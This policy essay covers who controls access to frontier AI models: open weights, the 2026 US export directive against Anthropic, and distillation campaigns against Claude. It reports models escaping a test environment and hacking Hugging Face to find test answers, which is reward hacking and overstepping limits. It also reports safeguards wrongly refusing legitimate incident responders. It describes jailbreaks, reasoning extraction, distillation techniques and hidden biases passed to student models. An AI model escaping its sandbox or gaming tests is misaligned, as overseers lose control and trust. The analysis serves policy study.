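Withholding a model's weights concentrates power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do, much as a social media company decides what people may post, while anyone with the skill can change how an open-weight model behaves. Open models also reduce the risk that many products depend on one model and fail together. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which threatened computers everywhere because so many used processors with similar designs.

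Recent actions by companies and governments give this objection some force. Fable 5's block on frontier AI development also hinders Anthropic's possible competitors, and in June a single US directive made Anthropic withdraw the model from everyone. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2 the same week and said the path to artificial general intelligence must never be "enclosed by high walls", as Invezz (2026) reported. In July David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He called them a duopoly by revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

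Z.ai made the argument again in August, when it introduced GLM-5.3 with a programme of free security checks for open-source software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Inc. Russia reported its reasoning that if a few people hold the most powerful weapons, everyone should have the best defence. But Z.ai also reserved the model's most sensitive offensive functions for verified users of its own service, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once they had the weights.

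These critics have commercial interests too. Z.ai competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hugging Face hosts open models. Open weights would leave much of the concentration in place. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights can do much about concentration in the markets for chips and computing power, and the public would still depend on the few companies that can afford to train a large model and choose to publish it.

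Researchers need the weights for some work on how models reason internally, and closed developers regularly retire models, so other scientists cannot repeat earlier experiments. Safeguards can also block legitimate research, such as a study that simulated toxic speech online. Vetted access could meet some of these needs, but researchers would have to ask permission from the company whose product they wanted to examine. Casper and colleagues, who study how to reduce the risks of open weights, accept that keeping some models closed might seriously hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. They also think it is unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones.

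### The responders at Hugging Face

The best-known example of harm to defenders comes from a breach in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company's security staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

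The company's staff first submitted the log, which included real attack commands and exploit code, to leading commercial models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked this material because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) observed that the choice of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack.

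The attacker turned out to be an American AI system. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests. No restriction on customers could have prevented the break-in. The attack did not require an open-weight model, although Hugging Face needed one to investigate it.

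Hugging Face did not argue from the episode that hosted models should drop their safeguards. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI later admitted the company to its trusted-access programme, according to Open Source For You (2026). Earlier enrolment might have solved the problem, but many victims of a breach will not have applied beforehand. However, few victims have Hugging Face's hardware and expertise. A hospital under attack would probably gain more from a hosted model that did not refuse its requests than from weights it had to run itself.

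The breach and the case of Uren's hacker together show why it is hard to sort users by what they type. The models helped the hacker, who falsely said he had permission, but refused the responders, who were telling the truth. A stricter filter will stop more people like the hacker but also more people like the responders. Uren concludes that a developer can only know whether a request is malicious by understanding the user's intent. Identity checks supply some of the missing information, but somebody then has to decide who qualifies, which raises the objection about power again.

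### Attackers and defenders do not move at the same speed

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concludes from the breach that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, so giving both the same new tool helps the gang first. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

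SaferAI's tests give him some support. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology, but it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Closed models also have weaknesses. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developers can still repair those models for every user.

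Papadatos' argument is strongest for skills such as writing exploits, where an attacker needs one success and a defender has to update every machine. It is weaker for the work that Hugging Face's staff did, because reading thousands of log entries helps the victim, who has the logs, much more than the intruder. Leaving dangerous skills out of open models would therefore suit both sides if developers could remove the ability to write exploits without also removing the ability to recognise them in a log.

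### How much the delay is worth

The claim that withholding is futile depends on others reproducing the capability soon. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier. That is ample time to repair a web browser that updates itself, but it may be far too little for a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated in years. Uren is right that such a delay cannot keep a skill from criminals permanently, but Anthropic claims only to give defenders a head start.

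The claim also depends on the delay being worth little, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues against this. It models a contest between attackers and defenders over newly found software flaws. When a developer releases an AI model publicly, both sides improve together and neither gains, which is known as a Red Queen's race. A temporary lead for defenders leaves society better off, because protection depends on the difference in capability between the two sides, not on how capable both are. The paper's model is simple, with at most three flaws in each release window. It takes repair speeds from published data, but its figures for the AI systems' capabilities had to be elicited because they could not be observed directly. The paper gives a reason to value delay but does not measure the value of any actual delay.

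The claims that withholding is futile and that it does harm also weaken each other somewhat. If open models catch up within months, a closed developer controls access only for that long, and the defenders it turns away can soon use something nearly as good, as Hugging Face did. Both claims can still be true if restrictions mostly affect people who obey the rules. But the harm then stays modest as long as good open models remain legal, and would become severe if governments banned them.

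Supporters of openness must also assume that it helps defence at least as much as attack. Tse and colleagues treat this as an open question that depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. The answer probably differs between areas. A software company can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own code, but the people depicted in the fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied gain nothing from having the same image generator as their abusers.

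## The case for government control over access

Supporters and critics of withholding mostly assume that the developer decides what to release. A third group thinks a company should not make that decision alone when the user might be a foreign army or intelligence service. Such a user doesn't have to steal a model if it can open an account to use it, and the company may have no way of noticing.

The US government gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls, which require companies to get a licence to send certain goods and technologies abroad. In 2022 it concluded that some foreign militaries would use advanced AI to plan and decide faster and more accurately, and to improve autonomous systems for work such as jamming and signals intelligence. By 2025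 it also thought that sending an advanced model to any other country raised the risk of theft or diversion, even if it went to a vetted recipient in an allied country with good export controls.

A government may also know things about a customer that a company does not. According to Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*, WIRED reported that US officials acted against Anthropic in June 2026 after learning that it had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company they believed had ties to China. The evidence for that belief is not public. If the report is accurate, it is a good example of what worries this group, because the customer had passed Anthropic's checks and did not need to defeat any safeguard.

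Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that AI companies have become gatekeepers for a strategic technology while facing strong commercial incentives that don't necessarily match the public interest. A company can also restrict access only to its own service. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it protested the government's action but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

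The remaining argument is that waiting is too dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that officials could use. The first asks whether a model gives an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere, which is much the same as asking about marginal risk. The second, a capability test, would let officials act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability test too easily, because "you can't un-export a capability" that has already spread, and proof that a model adds something new may come too late. This argument is weaker for a hosted model, which its developer can withdraw, than for published weights.

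### The directive of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that relied on voluntary cooperation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Officials could still require a licence under other laws, and did so ten days later.

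Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to Bloomberg, which saw a copy, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick did not explain why he had imposed it.

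The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

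The shutdown gives some support to those who distrust companies to control access. If Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, it had little chance of spotting a foreign intelligence officer. But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, because an intelligence service can work through an American's stolen account and nearly all foreign customers are harmless.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters report, put the number of organisations at more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them Glasswing members. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6, at the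 government's request, to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give officials early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Mythos 5 returned only to approved US organisations.

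### What a foreign user receives

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown describe on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

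Officials call such a notice an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly used these private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never so broadly. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking skills give the finding of military risk some factual basis, but they see no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

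It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. If an engineer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the weights stay on a server in the United States, where the model runs, and only text comes back. Reddie describes this as access to a capability crossing the border without possession of the technology. For years the Commerce Department did not consider such remote use an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, fell outside its rules.

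Lutnick's letter instead treats access through an API as a "release" of controlled technology. US rules already count giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as an export, known as a *deemed export*. If using a model amounts to receiving technology, a French engineer working in San Francisco needs a licence. National Law Review warned that companies would also have to trace indirect access, since many had connected the models to internal tools that foreign employees used.

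Mayer Brown's lawyers point to two weaknesses in this theory. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter does not identify any such item. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. On a narrower reading, officials were concerned only with what these models could produce, such as working attack code, and were not claiming power over AI models in general. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

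### The earlier rule on weights

The January 2025 framework avoided most of these difficulties because it controlled a file, the model's weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule exempted all published weights, and also any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. If larger open models had been released, the control would have covered fewer closed ones. This was in effect a crude test of marginal risk, though the bureau believed that no model yet met the computing threshold.

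Most export applications would have faced a presumption of refusal. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 friendly destinations for which officials would normally have approved exports, including Britain, Japan, Germany and South Korea.

In May 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework because it "would have stifled American innovation". The department did not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove it until November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A control on weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he used other powers. The control would not have helped him much, because it covered sending weights abroad, not using a model from abroad.

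| | January 2025 framework | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of the largest closed models | Two named models, including use through a service |
| Who needed approval | Exporters to any country, with approval presumed for 18 destinations | Anthropic, for any foreign person anywhere |
| Test | Computation used in training | Officials' judgement of the risk |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Not covered |
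| Form | Published rule, open to comment | Private letter |
| Outcome | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Lifted for Fable 5 on 30 June, partly eased for Mythos 5 |

The older rule was more predictable and treated allies better, but it would have done nothing to stop a hostile army from using a hosted model. The directive addressed that risk, though clumsily.

### Objections to the directive

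Many critics accepted that a government might need to restrict a model but objected to how this government had done it. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence there was of military-intelligence use, whether open-weight models had the same capabilities, and whether the department had skipped the public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem.

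Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that "is informed" letters, unlike ordinary licence applications, did not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Even if that is true, it does not settle the question about public notice. When a Democratic congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". This makes the scheme look less voluntary than Trump's order suggests.

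Secrecy has some justification, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, and an official letter can take effect within hours. But secrecy also leaves other developers guessing. Just Security observed that nobody could tell why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Hoefer worries that each private decision becomes a precedent, and that together these precedents will act as a rule nobody has debated.

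The trigger is also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. It also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

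Kessler told the House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Hoefer noted in the first days that reports of China-linked access to Mythos relied on a single source, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue with it.

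The terms on which the models returned suggest that officials had more than one concern. Fable 5 became available to everyone again once Anthropic had improved a classifier, which would fit a fear of jailbreaks. Mythos 5 returned only to named organisations, which would make sense if officials were also worried about who was using it. The Amazon report alone was weak grounds for shutting off either model, but an untrustworthy customer with access to Mythos 5 would have been a stronger reason to act, at least against that customer.

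Hoefer thinks the missing piece is a published standard that links test results to restrictions. Anthropic has begun drafting part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. But an official who thinks a sensitive capability is dangerous even if other tools provide it would not accept that score as a reason to do nothing, so the scale cannot settle the underlying disagreement.

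The directive also took the models away from defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that the organisations regaining Mythos 5 in late June included federal agencies, so the government had cut off some of its own agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

The exemptions then raised the question of who should choose. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI had made a similar complaint about Anthropic in April. Having a government choose instead of a company does not remove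 the favouritism that critics fear, though voters have at least some influence over a government.

Foreigners had an alternative in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out within days of the directive. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites CAISI's later finding that it was comparable overall to Opus 4.6, a US model about six months older. The directive still denied foreign users the strongest hacking capabilities, but they could get a capable general model elsewhere, and it gave them a reason to prefer suppliers that Washington could not cut off. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, this would hurt both the economies that relied on American AI and the companies that sold it.

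### Open weights since June

The government has since been much more lenient with open-weight models than with closed ones. In July, after Moonshot released the powerful Kimi K3, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Many large technology companies signed an open letter against regulating open weights. On 4 August, officials told the leading US developers that the new voluntary framework would exempt open-weight models, including Chinese ones, from testing. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* described this as a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

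Under this arrangement, officials review models that a developer can still withdraw but exempt models that nobody can withdraw. This is close to backwards if the concern is hostile armies, because an army would rather run a model where no American company can monitor its use. The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds. A Chinese company has little reason to submit its models for American review, and a US ban on Kimi or GLM might protect American users from flaws in the models but would not stop the Chinese armed forces from using them.

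Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious one. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other restricted countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already in place if their use changes. Running a downloaded model on a few chips falls far below the threshold, so the rule mainly affects training and very large-scale use.

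The November rule also extends the theory behind Lutnick's letter from models to chips. The bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, and that its authority for parts of the rule is therefore unclear. If a court rejected the theory for chips, that would probably weaken it for models too, although the chip rule has a stronger legal basis because the chips themselves were once exported.

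### Terms for allied governments

Allies have no published right of access to the strongest US models. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but talks over the terms dragged on and the June directive complicated them. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations.

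Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not get 5.1 either. Politico reported later that month that this was because the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Enikos carried the story in Greek as *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners saw the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. No one has described the request as legally binding, and the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

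The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (bdnews24, 2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a firmer demand than anything in the June order. Companies may again give Britain early access but are not required to.

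A short delay for allies may be reasonable if Washington uses it to repair American systems. But it would also hold up testing by the British institute, one of the few outside bodies with the staff and experience to attack a new model's safeguards. The institute had found ways past some of Fable 5's restrictions within days, and such testing is most useful before release, when a developer can still fix what the testers find.

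## Whether access can be given without giving away the capability

Structured access works only if people can use a model without acquiring the abilities that make it valuable. In 2022, Shevlane wanted controls against reproduction, and developers now put considerable effort into them. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) expected that effort to fail.

People sometimes bypass the safeguards on an AI service, and anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the service. Distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers, is a more basic problem because it requires only the answers that the developer sells.

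### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The student has usually already gone through pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge body of text. Distillation happens mostly during post-training, the shorter stage in which developers refine how the model performs particular tasks.

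The commonest method has two steps, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out. The distiller first sends the teacher a list of questions and saves the answers. The distiller then shows the student a question with the beginning of the teacher's answer and has it predict the next token. The student gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token the teacher actually used. Across the whole collection, training tries to make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

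Loss = −Σ log P(token *t* of answer *i*, given question *i* and the tokens before *t*), added up over every token of every answer

The logarithm makes the student's largest errors count most. The teacher's token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 0.01.

*SODA* (2026) notes that outsiders who distil GPT-5 or Claude have to work from text alone. It also describes a newer method in which a third model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student learns to write answers that the third model rates highly. This method corrects the student's own answers as well as showing it the teacher's, which is all that simple copying does.

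A model can also help train another by grading answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against scoring guides. A developer can use such marks as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, gets a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Even a service that returned only marks would therefore pass on some capability.

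### What a full answer gives away

If a programmer asks a model to find the fault in a long program, the final result might be "line 88", a few tokens long. The model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards the answer, might run to two thousand tokens and include the causes it considered, the checks it made and the ideas it dropped. Each token adds a term to the loss, so the trace gives the student hundreds of times as many corrections as the result alone. The trace also shows steps the student could reuse on a different program, which a student trained only on "line 88" would have to work out for itself.

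Some services have also returned token probabilities, which show what else the model might have written and how likely each alternative was. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists these, along with reasoning traces and detailed answers, among the rich outputs that let competitors copy a model without paying to develop it.

This explains why developers have started to hide their models' reasoning. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Google quickly stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models, probably because it feared distillation. Some prominent early research on reasoning had used those traces, so honest researchers lost a useful source too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds. This makes a stolen transcript less useful for training.

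Hiding a model's reasoning does not always stop others from extracting it. One laboratory sent Claude more than twelve thousand trial requests to see which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. A distiller can keep trying through thousands of failures if each request costs little.

Hidden reasoning lowers the value of each exchange, and banning accounts limits how many exchanges a distiller gets. Distillers are hard to identify because a single request usually looks innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts and tries to trace the accounts to an organisation, so it can ban the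 whole group. It can also ask customers it suspects to prove their identity.

Researchers know little about how well these defences work against a determined opponent. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes them as at an early stage, and proposes judging them against a stated *query budget* (how many requests the distiller can make) and *data budget* (how many different questions the distiller has). Some defences slightly alter the model's answers to spoil them for training. Nobody can say whether these work without specifying what the distiller can do, because a defence that holds against ten thousand requests may fail against ten million.

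### What passes to the student

Recent experiments on distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, show that quite a lot passes to the student model, including things neither developer intended, but that some properties pass much more easily than others. In 2023, researchers had found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style much better than its abilities, and many people took this as reassurance that distillation was mostly superficial.

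*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned teacher models on questions from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, then trained student models on the teachers' answers to other tasks. The students picked up knowledge connected with the benchmark without seeing its questions. The researchers also gave teachers a hidden tendency to refuse in certain circumstances. This tendency passed only weakly to students trained on the teachers' text, but much more strongly to students trained on the teachers' probabilities for each token. Withholding those probabilities therefore protects some of what a model has learned.

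Habits can pass through text more easily. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The teacher models had a bias towards deleting things, and the researchers measured how often student models trained on their outputs chose deletion.

| Size of student | Students of the biased teacher | Baseline |
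|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| 14 billion | 33.1% | 3.8% |
| 32 billion | 22.8% | 6.6% |

Three training runs of the smallest student, identical except for their random starting points, gave deletion rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. The effect was also smaller in the larger models, and even those are far smaller than a frontier model. But in every configuration, students on average deleted more often than their baseline.

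Even the name a model uses for itself can pass to another model this way. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teacher models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and threw out any that named a model or a company. Open models fine-tuned on the remaining answers often began to call themselves GPT or Claude.

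A developer who wants to withhold a dangerous skill cares more about whether distillation passes on skills than whether it passes on names and habits, but the published evidence on skills is thinner. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation considerably improved student models at coding, reasoning and working as agents, with fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories have collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, which it thinks is because general reasoning carries over between fields. Anthropic gave no figures for either finding, and it benefits if governments take distillation seriously. If it is right, blocking dangerous subjects on a public service protects less than it appears to.

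The US State Department said in an April cable, seen by Reuters and quoted in The Standard, that models from covert distillation campaigns "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" for a fraction of the cost but do not match the original's full performance. The finding about benchmark knowledge makes this plausible, since a student model can inherit its teacher's familiarity with a test.

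This somewhat complicates the American case against distillation. The less a distilled model learns, the less a hostile army gains from it and the less distillation harms national security. Both accounts could be right if distilled models learn a great deal in subjects where distillers collect many examples, such as coding, and much less elsewhere. That would be good news for developers who block dangerous subjects, but Anthropic's own research on this point is discouraging.

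### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It based its accusations on technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases on information from other companies that had seen the same people on their own services. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, but Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that Anthropic's account was the most detailed.

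The three companies wanted somewhat different things. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning and grades, and also had it rewrite politically sensitive questions into forms Chinese censors would accept. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. MiniMax, which made by far the most requests, wanted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

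Bans worked only temporarily. The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, and a new account replaced each one Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. In September Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, and the numbers were far larger.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
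|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so Anthropic could not have prevented this by closing SenseTime's accounts. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had saved the replies for training. These figures include only what Anthropic noticed, and part of the increase since February may be due to better detection.

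Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to vetted organisations. This is some evidence that trusted access resists distillation better than public access does. Someone who can open thousands of accounts on a public service would find it hard to pass vetting as thousands of different organisations, such as power companies.

Z.ai's campaign is the best direct evidence on whether blocking a subject stops others from copying the capability. Before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills from Fable 5, the public model whose classifiers stop most cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic, the classifiers degraded the results so much that Z.ai gave up. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and another US company's leading model, because they judged both to have weaker safeguards. They used the other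 company's model as the main teacher and Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers.

Fable's restrictions worked, but GLM-5.3 still had sensitive offensive functions. When a distiller can choose among teacher models, protection against distillation depends on the most poorly guarded capable model.

By late November the defences seemed to be having more effect. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies. They said the safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release that month, was delayed. Moonshot had found it so hard to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta.

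The same companies were also losing access to advanced chips abroad. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that measures against distillation mainly delay updates to existing models, because they interfere with post-training, while a shortage of computing power disrupts the long pretraining runs needed for new flagship models. Uren's prediction looks partly right. American developers haven't stopped distillation, but they have slowed it and pushed it towards other teacher models.

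### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. It came close to the best closed models on general tests. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis bases on nine evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Fable 5 scored 60.

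On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. NDTV quoted his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of US models, which let it switch between access methods to avoid detection. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation entirely unfounded.

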